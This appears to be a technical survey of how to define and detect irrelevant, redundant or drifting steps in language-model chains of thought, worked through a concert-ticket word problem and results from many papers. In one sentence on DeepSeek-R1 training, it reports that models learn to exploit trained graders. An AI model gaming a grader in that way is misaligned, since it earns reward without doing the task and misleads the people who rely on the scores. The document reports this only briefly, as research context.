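# Detecting Irrelevant or Drifting Steps in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

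## Chain-of-thought reasoning and what makes a step relevant

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. Most current models write out some working before they answer a problem in arithmetic or logic. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. A step is one unit of it, usually a sentence, a line or a paragraph.

Some steps in a chain of thought don help answer the question. A chain may include an unnecessary calculation, repeat itself, or drift from the original problem to a similar one. Such steps use computing time, and a reader trying to trace where the answer came from may mistake them for part of the explanation. There are several kinds of automatic checks for these steps, but deciding what to check for is less straightforward than it seems, because people easily confuse an irrelevant step with a false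 one or with one that doesn't affect the answer.

A small problem helps to keep these apart. It comes, with changes, from *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), which proposes that a language model check each step of a chain. Tickets for a concert cost 40 dollars each. Mr. Doe bought 10 of them. Mr. Benson bought 12, with 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth. What did Mr. Benson pay? A model might write:

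1. Mr. Doe paid 10 × 40 = 400 dollars.
2. Without a discount, Mr. Benson would pay 12 × 40 = 480 dollars.
3. The discount is 2 dollars on each of 2 tickets, so 4 dollars.
4. Mr. Benson paid 480 − 4 = 476 dollars.

All four steps are true and the answer is right. Step 1 is irrelevant because the question is about Benson's bill, and no later step uses Doe's.

### How the steps come about

In 2022, researchers usually got a model to produce a chain of thought by showing it examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems with written-out reasoning into the prompt (the text the model receives) before the new question. This raised the share of problems that Google's PaLM 540B solved on GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022),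 in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without examples. Adding only the words "Let's think step by step" raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, though eight worked examples still did somewhat better, at 48.7%.

Today's reasoning models need neither. Their developers train them to write long chains, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published one such recipe. For each question the procedure samples 16 responses and gives each a reward $r_i$, which depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the reasoning sits between the required tags. It then scores each response against its group:

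$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and 4 have the right answer. Each correct response then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole response, so a useless paragraph in a correct response gets the same +1.73 as the paragraph that solved the problem. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. It also chose not to use trained models to grade answers or steps, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the chains grew steadily longer as the model began rechecking its work and trying other approaches.

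However the chain comes about, the model generates every token from all the text before it. If $q$ is the question and $r_1, \dots, r_i$ are the steps so far, the next step is a draw from

$$P(r_{i+1} \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_i).$$

Doe's 400 dollars is therefore part of the input to steps 2, 3 and 4, and nothing removes it. This is easy to see in the procedure of Kojima and colleagues, which runs the model twice. The first run produces the reasoning. The second receives the question and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and completes the sentence.

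Wei and colleagues tested whether the earlier text matters. When their examples placed the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. It was also about the same when the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, with one dot for each character in the equation it needed. So the gain depended on both the content of the reasoning and its position before the answer. However, these results are averages over many problems for models from 2022, so they show that chains matter but not whether any particular step does. Conditioning means each step can affect what follows, but the 400 dollars may well have no effect.

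### Cutting a chain into steps

Checking a reasoning step requires deciding where it ends, and the field has no agreed rule for this. *TRACES* (2026) lists four families of method: splitting at tokens or sentences, splitting at paragraphs, placing boundaries during generation (using special markers or the model's uncertainty), and having a language model divide the text. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every double newline, while *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* splits at single newlines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends splitting at newlines by pointing out that PRM800K, a large dataset of human-labelled solution steps, also relies on them, but acknowledges that few direct tests of any scheme exist.

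Splitting at blank lines works poorly when a model uses single line breaks, or few breaks of any kind. It can also break up code and long algebra. To reduce this, *Reasoning Jury* requires a sentence-ending mark before the blank line. *ATTNPO* (2026) adds signal phrases. "Wait" starts a new segment wherever it occurs, while "First" or "Therefore" does so only after a blank line. This is meant to isolate passages of doubt and rechecking so that training can penalise the redundant ones. Other schemes split by meaning. *StepWiser* (2025) asks for chunks with a single purpose, so a switch from solving to verifying starts a new one. *AbductionBench* (2026) has a language model follow the chain's own numbering where it exists and otherwise split at each inference.

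How the chain is divided into steps matters quite a lot on the ticket problem. Suppose the model had written steps 1 and 2 on one line. A check that gives one verdict per line would have to pass that line because it contains Benson's 480 dollars, and so would miss Doe's irrelevant 400. The share of irrelevant steps would fall from one in four to zero, even though the chain's wording had not changed. Dividing the chain very finely causes the opposite problem, because "so 4 dollars" is not recognisably about anything on its own.

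Splitting real chains at blank lines works fairly well by one measure, which is whether each segment expresses a single kind of mental process. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that 82.2% of blank-line segments contain exactly one kind, about 16% contain two, and the rest contain more. On a sample of 100 chains, splitting by sentence instead raised the single-kind share from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of segments per chain from 111.7 to 182.3, which increased the cost of labelling.

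Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, tested the effect of step size on error detection directly. They took reasoning chains from EntailmentBank, a dataset of multi-step deductions, planted errors in them, and measured how closely an automatic correctness score tracked the presence of an error. The measure is Somers' D, a rank correlation on which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For "swap" errors, one of three planted kinds, the results were:

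| What counts as a step | Correlation with swap errors |
|---|---|
| A single claim within a sentence | 0.28 |
| A sentence | 0.38 |
| The whole chain | 0.13 |

Claim-sized steps also did worse than sentences on planted hallucinations, and treating the whole chain as one step did worse on all three kinds. On this evidence, sentences are a sensible default. However, the comparison concerns a score for correctness, and the best unit for catching a false step may not be the best for catching an irrelevant one.

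Chain length also matters in practice. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split chains from the Qwen3 family of open models into steps at blank lines. Chains ran from dozens of steps to more than a hundred with the models' "thinking" mode off, and from hundreds to more than a thousand with it on. Length also varied by problem, with a median of 11 to 15 steps for GSM8K but about 300 for AIME problems in thinking mode. Checking each step against everything before it takes so much computation in long chains that Du and colleagues excluded the 19% of thinking-mode chains with more than 600 steps, which presumably had the most opportunity to drift.

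### True, relevant, redundant, necessary

A step is valid if it contains no factual, logical or arithmetic error. A valid step can still be useless, as Doe's 400 dollars shows. Steps that are relevant but invalid are just as common. For example, "12 × 40 = 470" is false, but it attempts to calculate the quantity the solution needs. A correct final answer does not guarantee that the steps are valid either. In the original version of the ticket example, one step contradicts the step before it and another subtracts 4 from 480 and gets 478 dollars, but the last line still gives the correct answer of 476.

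Relevance is harder to define. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* asked human raters to judge whether a step helps reach the final solution, and acknowledges that such judgements are partly subjective. A step can share the question's subject matter without being relevant. Step 1 takes its name, price and quantity straight from the question but contributes nothing to the solution.

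The arithmetic in a step doesn't determine its relevance either. The problem can also be solved by adding the cost of Benson's first ten tickets, 10 × 40 = 400 dollars, to the cost of the other two at 38 dollars each, which gives 400 + 76 = 476. The calculation that went unused in step 1 is half of this solution. A chain could even begin with Doe's 400 dollars and continue, "Mr. Benson paid the same for his first ten tickets, plus 76." Step 1 would then be relevant, with its wording unchanged, because a later step used it. A check that reads only the question and the steps so far cannot always tell these cases apart. It can flag a step as unpromising, which is often good enough, but that is a weaker claim than calling the step irrelevant.

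A redundant step is valid and on the subject but adds nothing to what earlier steps established. The sentence "So the full price of Mr. Benson's tickets is 480 dollars" would be redundant after step 2 but useful in place of it. Doe's bill is irrelevant because, although it is new information, it wouldn't help this solution even if it came first. The literature often blurs redundancy and irrelevance. Prasad and colleagues call a step informative if it provides new information that helps toward the answer, so both repetition and irrelevance count as failures of informativeness, and their label for planted irrelevant sentences is short for "redundant". Grouping the two is reasonable if the aim is to shorten chains, but less so if the concern is drift, because a model that repeats itself is still working on the problem.

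Necessity has two meanings. A step is logically necessary to a solution if the later steps do not follow without it. Step 3 is logically necessary to the chain as written, since the 4 in step 4 has no other source, though the second method solves the problem without it. A step is empirically necessary if the model's answer depends on it. One can test this by restarting the model many times from just before the step and from just after it, and comparing how often it reaches the same answer. The difference between the two rates is the step's advantage.

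Du and colleagues point out that a step's logical necessity and its advantage don't always match. Their example is a Boolean expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any starting point. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have worked that part out anyway. The same would very likely be true of step 3 of the ticket chain in any current model. An irrelevant step, meanwhile, can have a nonzero advantage. If the stray 400 sometimes led the model to take the discount off Doe's bill, step 1 would have a negative advantage. So whether a step is true, whether it is about the question, and whether the answer depends on it have to be judged separately.

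### An early experiment with irrelevant examples

The best-known evidence that relevance and validity are separate properties dates from when models learned the format from worked examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) took the standard examples for GSM8K, damaged the reasoning in different ways, and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 problems. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many remain. The "invalid" version computes how many more chocolates the sister has, introduces an unexplained 6, and still reaches the correct answer, 39. The "irrelevant" version keeps the question, but its reasoning is about Patricia, who is growing her hair to donate it, and uses different numbers throughout.

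The researchers also changed the words and the numbers separately, and repeated the tests on later or differently trained models. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Reasoning in the examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant words, original numbers | 32.8 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
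| Original words, irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 | 64.6 |
| Irrelevant words and numbers | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |

With invalid reasoning in its examples, text-davinci-002 kept about four fifths of its normal accuracy, but with wholly irrelevant reasoning it did worse than with none. Mismatched answers may account for some of that drop, because the invalid examples still end on the correct answer, while the wholly irrelevant ones end on the answer to another problem (21 instead of 39). But examples with the original words and irrelevant numbers also have mismatched answers, and they lowered accuracy far less. Accuracy collapsed only when both the words and the numbers were unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the chains the model wrote after seeing such examples, and 15 were irrelevant, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs.

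This experiment measures what happens when a person puts irrelevant reasoning into the demonstrations in a prompt. It does not estimate the harm from an irrelevant step that the model itself writes in an otherwise sound chain, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

The effect has also faded. None of the kinds of damage to the examples affected Flan-PaLM, whose developers had trained it on chains of thought for similar tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for newer open models such as the Qwen2.5 series. Worked examples no longer improved these models' mathematical reasoning and mainly set the format of the answer. Part of the earlier benefit came from how answers were scored, because common test scripts looked for the answer where models without examples did not put it. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with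 "XXX" lowered performance only slightly in most settings. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from examples.

*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), however, reports that enough examples can make a model depart from the habits it learned in training, and that misleading examples make it unstable. The tests cover only a few datasets, mostly in mathematics, but they suggest that a bad example in the prompt can probably still do harm. People now mostly give reasoning models a question without examples, though, and in those cases the models cannot have copied irrelevant steps from them.

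## How steps lose contact with the question

A model's chain of thought can wander even without bad examples to copy. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts the errors in model-written chains into nine types: grammar, factuality, hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing step, coherency, commonsense and arithmetic. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of such schemes, reduces them to four properties. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the problem, valid if it contains no error, and coherent if earlier steps supply what it relies on. It has utility if it contributes to the correct answer. A step can lack several of these properties at once.

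Most of the departures below are failures of utility, and the names for them vary. Golovneva and colleagues use "redundancy" for what this report calls irrelevance, and "repetition" for a restated step. Lee and Hockenmaier found that other authors call a step redundant if removing it doesn't affect the reasoning, which would also cover Mr. Doe's 400 dollars.

### Kinds of departure

Doe's bill is a correct side calculation that is plainly irrelevant. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, had GPT-4o write less obvious irrelevant steps and added them to solutions of grade-school problems. One solution calculates the cost of the adults' tickets to a game as 10 × 8 = 80. An added remark is that the group's total of 124 dollars leaves no remainder if ticket prices are whole numbers. The remark matches the tone of the solution but doesn't help solve the problem.

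Another added remark brings in information from outside the problem, namely that the adults chose to spend their money on tickets rather than on food and drink at the game. Lee and Yu asked for true remarks, but paying 80 dollars for tickets does not imply this. Some problems do require outside facts. In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, Shelley is from Virginia and is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish, and the question is whether she will be near the Pacific this weekend. Answering requires knowing that the market is in Seattle, which the problem does not mention. GPT-3 instead added that Virginia is on the East Coast, wrote that the market could be anywhere in the world, and answered no.

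Some steps add nothing. After 10 × 8 = 80, a chain may repeat the line or paraphrase it as "10 multiplied by 8 equals 80". It may also include a circular check. One of Lee and Yu's examples doubles the 80 to get 160, halves it, and concludes that 80 was right. This would return any starting number, so it could never expose an error. Their other example divides the 80 by 10 adults to recover the price of 8 dollars. That check would have exposed a wrong product and is unnecessary only because the product was right. Similarly, *ATTNPO* instructs annotators that extra verification is "usually" redundant when the reasoning is already correct. Its instructions also label a wrong step redundant if it makes no progress, which is a broader definition than the one used here.

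Excessive splitting spreads one operation over several steps. In Lee and Yu's version, the chain takes separate steps to identify the 10 adults, identify 8 as the number to multiply by, multiply, and state the result. In *ENTRA*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2026) list such splitting, along with repetition and needless verification, as forms of "overthinking". One example they cite from earlier work is the model QwQ-32B using over 900 tokens and more than ten solution paths to answer 2 + 3.

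A chain may also answer a similar but different question. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem about a polynomial of degree 5 that asks for p(8). The chain restates it as a polynomial of degree 3, looks for p(6), and boxes an answer. Only the restatement conflicts with the problem, but the later steps would be useless even if they were all correct. Dropping a constraint is a smaller version of the same error. Suppose Mr. Benson buys twelve tickets and gets 5% off each one after the tenth. If a model leaves out the condition about the tenth ticket, it takes 5% off all twelve and gets 456 dollars.

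The remaining departures are visible only across several steps. A model may switch approach too early, such as by pricing Benson's first ten tickets and then writing "Alternatively" before it prices the other two. It may also abandon a correct answer, such as by reaching 476 and then changing it to 456 after raising the possibility that the discount covers every ticket. The closest of the nine types is coherency, which covers steps that contradict each other, but no label on a single step describes these errors.

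### Four meanings of "drift"

Researchers use "drift" for several of these departures, and a result about one often says little about another.

*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that check numerical claims. It defines "reasoning drift" as leaving an accurate line of reasoning by misreading the evidence or fixing on a side aspect of the claim. In its main example, the claim is that remittances reached a record of over 400 billion Kenyan shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence gives that figure and another gives 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model treats the two as conflicting and fails to confirm the claim. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the reasoning on 100 claims and had two people correct the labels, only 69% of which were right. After correction, about 34% of the cases showed drift. The category is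 rather broad, because failing to convert a currency is as much an ordinary error as a loss of focus.

In work on video, drift means that the reasoning is no longer based on the video. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, describe a clip in which a person picks up what looks like a hairdryer and puts it on the floor. The model writes that the person plugs it in, then reasons from that invented event. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered the accuracy of the three open models they tested. Accuracy fell most on quick perceptual questions, such as whether the scene changes, and rose on tasks such as counting movements.

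Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, use "prompt and stem drift" for a chain that gradually departs from the wording of the task by omitting a constraint, dropping a detail of the case, or giving a variable a new meaning. They take this category from earlier literature, and their own experiment instead tests whether a model follows the clinical procedure for sudden hearing loss. A step-by-step prompt cut compliant outcomes from 54.5% to 25.1% for the target condition but raised them from 1.6% to 58.9% for the contrasting one. The prompt moved the failures from one condition to the other, which is not evidence that long chains lose track of the case.

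Answer drift is the only one of the four with an exact definition. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, extract from a chain every point at which the model commits to an answer, which gives a sequence $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_K$. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, the chain shows answer drift when

$$\hat a_K \neq a^* \quad\text{and}\quad \hat a_i = a^* \ \text{for some } i < K.$$

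The ticket chain that goes from 476 to 456 qualifies, but the two cases that Lee and colleagues print do not clearly qualify. In one, the model reaches the correct answer, 279, and rechecks it until it runs out of tokens. It never delivers a final answer, but the last answer it wrote was correct.

Answer drift and losing contact with the question can each occur without the other. A model can abandon a correct answer even though every step addresses the question, and a chain that solves the wrong problem from its first line never has a correct answer to abandon. The definition of answer drift also requires the correct answer, so it suits training and research but can't be used to detect drift while a model works on a problem nobody has solved.

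### Irrelevant facts in the prompt

Some steps drift because the question itself contains irrelevant information. The ticket problem mentions Mr. Doe only to prompt an irrelevant calculation, and several test sets use the same kind of distraction. *GSM-IC*, from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), starts from 100 grade-school problems that at least one prompting method of the time could solve. Templates produce 58,052 variants by adding one irrelevant sentence to a problem, on or off its topic, usually with a number that is either plausible or far too large. Because the original problems were easy, a failure on a variant probably comes from the added sentence. The tested models were easily distracted, but they predate the current kind of reasoning training.

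Later experiments evaluate the steps as well as the answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) represents each problem as a network of quantities, in which one path leads to the answer and everything off that path is a distractor. The experimenter can set the number of distractors and the length of the path separately. Since the correct path is known, a program can compare each of the model's steps with it.

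*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) takes a looser approach. For each of 300 problems, GPT-4o adds a remark that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer, then judges whether each step of a solution wrongly relies on it. A step that mentions the remark only to dismiss it, such as "Mr. Doe's tickets don't matter here", counts as sound. A check that searched for the distractor's words would wrongly flag that step.

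Models can do unnecessary work even when a problem contains no distractor. *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (2024) removes the last sentence of a problem and asks instead for a quantity that the remaining text already states, so no calculation is needed. This produced 2,978 question-answer pairs, and the paper estimates that about 85% of them are valid.

### Unhelpful thoughts in the model's own chain

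Since a stray thought stays in the input to every later step, Yang and colleagues tested how well models recover from one. They used five DeepSeek R1-Distill models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, science and coding, and prepared four kinds of thought:

- uninformative rambling, such as "Let me break this down step by step", with no content from the problem;
- reasoning about an unrelated question, such as one on photosynthesis;
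- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- an attempt at the right question that ends on a wrong answer.

In the first experiment, the models only had to classify a thought as helpful or not. They did well on everything except the wrong attempts, and the larger models were close to perfect on unrelated thoughts. In the second, the researchers placed the thought at the start of the model's own reasoning and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by up to 92% of its original value.

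So a model can recognise a thought as unhelpful and still follow it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classification prompt told the model what to look for, for example by asking whether the thought solved the given question or a different one. The second experiment did not ask this. But telling the model to look for mistakes in its reasoning changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for wrong attempts and full-length altered questions, though the models still reached only about half their normal accuracy or less.

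Larger models were not better at resisting inserted text. When that text was only the first tenth of an unrelated thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28, the model continued the unrelated line of thought. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the failures, but only to check a detail within that line. The word "wait" in a chain is therefore poor evidence that the model has compared its reasoning with the question.

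These experiments show that earlier text can keep a model reasoning in the wrong direction, but not how often models go wrong this way on their own. A model working on a polynomial is unlikely to start writing about photosynthesis. The slightly altered question is the most realistic of the four. The experiments tested open models from early 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current systems.

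Luo and colleagues propose a related cause for drift in video reasoning: as the chain grows, the model's own text outweighs the visual evidence. They support it with a simple calculation. If each step is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a chain of $T$ steps contains no error with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T \approx 1 - T\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance that a chain has no errors is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100 (the approximation on the right works only while $T\varepsilon$ is small). But the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one. It also applies to any long chain, with or without a video, so it gives no particular reason to think that text crowds out images.

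Splitting a claim into sub-questions, a common technique for complex claims, may also draw a model away from the central fact. In the fact-checking experiments by Chungkham and colleagues, splitting lowered the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy across the possible verdicts, from 53.2 to 51.8 when a trained verifier picked the best of several chains. The researchers attribute the drop to sub-questions about side aspects. With majority voting instead, the score hardly changed, so the effect is small at best.

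### Switching too early

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "underthinking" for leaving a promising approach before following it far enough. Lee and colleagues cite this paper for a link between drift and switching between thoughts. They looked for the same behaviour by counting phrases such as "let me try another" and "dead end", which they report are 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in incorrect chains than in correct ones.

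This is a raw count, and incorrect chains are longer, so it is weaker evidence that switching causes failure than it seems. The list of phrases also includes "alternatively", which can introduce a second check as easily as a change of approach. Lee and colleagues more carefully analyzed 960 chains that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for AIME 2024, grouping them by length and counting occurrences per 100 words. Switching phrases were then rare in all groups. Repeated calculations better distinguished incorrect chains from correct ones. In the shortest fifth of chains, incorrect ones recomputed the same numbers 14.6 times per 100 words, compared with 4.9 times for correct ones.

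Difficulty could explain much of the remaining link between changing approach and failing, since hard problems make both more likely. On hard problems, Lee and colleagues found that the model either finished within about 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or went on for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy. The long chains may well be long because the model was stuck, in which case staying with the first approach would not have helped. The order of events is clearer when a model abandons a correct answer. Lee and colleagues cite *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which found that explicit doubt came before the change of approach in over 67% of the cases where further reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

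### How much of a chain is surplus

The largest measurements concern steps that come after the model has enough to answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took correct chains from four open reasoning models of 2025 and cut them short. They kept the first step, forced the model to stop thinking and answer, then tried the first two steps, and so on. If $k^*$ is the smallest number of steps that yields the correct answer and $N$ is the length of the chain, the surplus is

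$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on a problem about where the function log x² is defined. The first step was enough, so $\rho$, the share of unnecessary steps, was $1 - 1/86$, or 98.8%. On a problem about converting between number bases, it needed all 45 of its steps, so $\rho$ was zero.

Zhai and colleagues repeated the test by giving the same shortened chains to an outside reader, GPT-4o-mini, and asking it for the answer. The table shows the average surplus over 1,880 correct chains for GSM8K and for MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

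| Model | Problems | Surplus for the model itself | Surplus for an outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| | MATH-500 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| | MATH-500 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

The models could still answer correctly without the last 61% to 93% of their steps. The share fell on harder problems, but it was still 46% to 85% on the hardest level of MATH-500.

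These percentages don't measure how many steps are irrelevant. After the first step on log x², DeepSeek-R1 derived the same result again in different ways and discussed which base the logarithm had and whether the expression might mean something else, and nearly all of that is about the question. Conversely, an irrelevant step near the start of a chain counts as needed if the model answers correctly only after a later step.

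The figures may also overstate how much the kept steps contribute. In six of the eight rows, the median chain needed only its first step, and the test has no condition with zero steps. A model that answers correctly after one step may be solving the problem from the question alone. That would help explain why Qwen3's surplus drops from about 91% to 31% on MATH-500 when another model has to find the answer, although Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style. The definition is also generous because it takes the first correct answer even if a slightly longer piece of the chain would have produced a wrong one.

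Deleting steps one at a time gives an even more extreme but less informative result. Only 0.9% of deletions on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K changed the answer, but this method leaves in place the end of the chain, which usually contains the answer. For QwQ-32B, the reader was right every time with just the last 5% of a chain.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus text that models write to rewards that depend only on the final answer, and they offer a proof in a simplified setting where a problem requires $K$ successful moves. At each step, the model can stop, idle, or attempt a move that succeeds with probability $p$. It earns the reward if it has at least $K$ successes when it stops. They conclude that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal, since one more attempt can only help.

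That is true only if the model cannot detect which attempts have succeeded. If it can, it may stop right after the $K$th success, which guarantees the reward after an average of $K/p$ attempts. The proof overlooks this case because it assumes that the number of attempts is independent of their outcomes. Still, a reward that ignores length provides no incentive to remove idle steps. This weaker claim fits DeepSeek-R1, where every paragraph of a correct response gets the same credit, but it only explains why surplus steps survive, not why they appear.

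A step can also be worth writing even if it proves surplus in hindsight. Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether a step was written in vain from whether the model still needs it, and $\rho$ measures only the second. Because they count only correct chains, checking looks more wasteful than it is. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 problems out of 100, and rechecking repairs 10 of the other 20. Rechecking raises the score from 80 to 90, yet it counts as surplus in 80 of the 90 correct chains.

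If a model tries to factor an equation, fails, and solves it another way, the final solution does not need the failed attempt. But the model could not have known that before trying, and the attempt may have ruled something out. It is much harder to recognise when further work stops being useful while the chain is still growing. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping as soon as two steps in a row ended on the same number. This cut DeepSeek-R1's output on MATH-500 by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result just before the final calculation.

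## Comparing a step with the question by similarity and entailment

The cheapest automatic check for an irrelevant step measures how close the step is in meaning to the question. It relies on an encoder, a small neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings can serve as a measure of similarity:

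$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little to do with each other. The check embeds the step and each sentence of the question, takes the highest cosine, and flags the step if it falls below a threshold. This takes very little computation. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which trains its own similarity model to find redundant steps, reports a time of about 21 milliseconds per question, compared with about 93 for an entailment model.

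### The closest sentence in the question

Golovneva and colleagues give the standard formula. If $h_i$ is a step and $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the sentences of the problem, the step's alignment is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}.$$

Adding 1 to the cosine and halving the sum gives a score between 0 and 1, so a completely unrelated step with a cosine of 0 still scores 0.5. Several scores for a whole chain use this quantity, and some also need a reference solution, which is a worked solution already accepted as good. In the table, $\alpha_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the same alignment, computed against the steps of the reference instead of the sentences of the problem.

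| Score | Formula | Low when | Needs a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | mean of $\alpha_i$ | steps are on average far from the question | no |
| Repetition | $(1 - \max_{j<i} \cos(h_i,h_j))/2$ | a step closely matches an earlier one | no |
| Redundancy | $\min_i \alpha_i^{\text{ref}}$ | a step has no counterpart in the reference | yes |
| Hallucination | $1 - \max_i\,(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_i^{\text{ref}})$ | a step is far from both | yes |

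In the ticket problem, an alignment threshold could keep the irrelevant step about Mr. Doe's bill and remove the discount step, which the solution needs. The cosines here are invented but plausible. "Mr. Doe paid 10 × 40 = 400 dollars" shares a name and two numbers with the question, so suppose its highest cosine is 0.8, which gives an alignment of 0.90. "The discount is 2 dollars on each of 2 tickets, so 4 dollars" shares much less, so suppose its highest cosine is 0.3, which gives 0.65. A threshold of 0.75 then removes the discount and keeps Doe's bill. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any value high enough to remove Doe's bill also removes the discount.

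A reference solution helps identify the irrelevant step. If it consists of steps 2 to 4 of the original chain, the discount step now has an exact counterpart and scores 1.00. Doe's bill has only a near match in Benson's 12 × 40 = 480, with a cosine of, say, 0.7 and an alignment of 0.85. The redundancy score is therefore 0.85, and it correctly singles out Doe's bill.

The hallucination score does worse, although Golovneva and colleagues intend it for irrelevant steps. They multiply the two distances so that the score doesn't penalise common knowledge that appears in the reference but not in the problem. As a result, the score can hardly detect an irrelevant step made from the problem's own facts. For Doe's bill, the product is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so the chain scores 0.985, which is almost perfect.

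Comparing steps with a reference solution can misjudge them. If the reference calculates the price of Benson's first ten tickets as 10 × 40 = 400, Doe's bill closely matches it, and the valid 480 looks unnecessary. Lee and Yu object to reference-based scores because several chains may be valid and the reference isn't necessarily the most efficient. Like the definition of answer drift, these scores are also of little use on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

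Informativeness, another score from the same suite, averages the alignment from the steps to the question and from the question to the steps. It drops when a chain leaves part of the question unused, so on the ticket problem it penalises a solution for correctly ignoring Mr. Doe.

Thresholds are also hard to transfer between datasets. Golovneva and colleagues found that scores separate sound chains from damaged ones well within one dataset, but that the whole range of scores shifts from one dataset to the next. For one similarity score, a threshold of about 0.95 picks out chains with repetition in EntailmentBank. In EQASC, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, the same threshold would flag almost every chain, including the undamaged ones.

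### Topic is not use

A better encoder might score the discount step correctly. It still could not show whether the step about Doe's bill is irrelevant, because that depends on whether a later step reuses the 400 dollars, and similarity to the question measures only whether a step is on topic.

This makes the check reasonable for detecting abrupt changes of subject, such as a step about photosynthesis in a polynomial problem, but poorly suited to detecting a chain that solves a slightly altered problem. For example, if a chain calculates p(6) instead of p(8), its steps stay very close to the question throughout.

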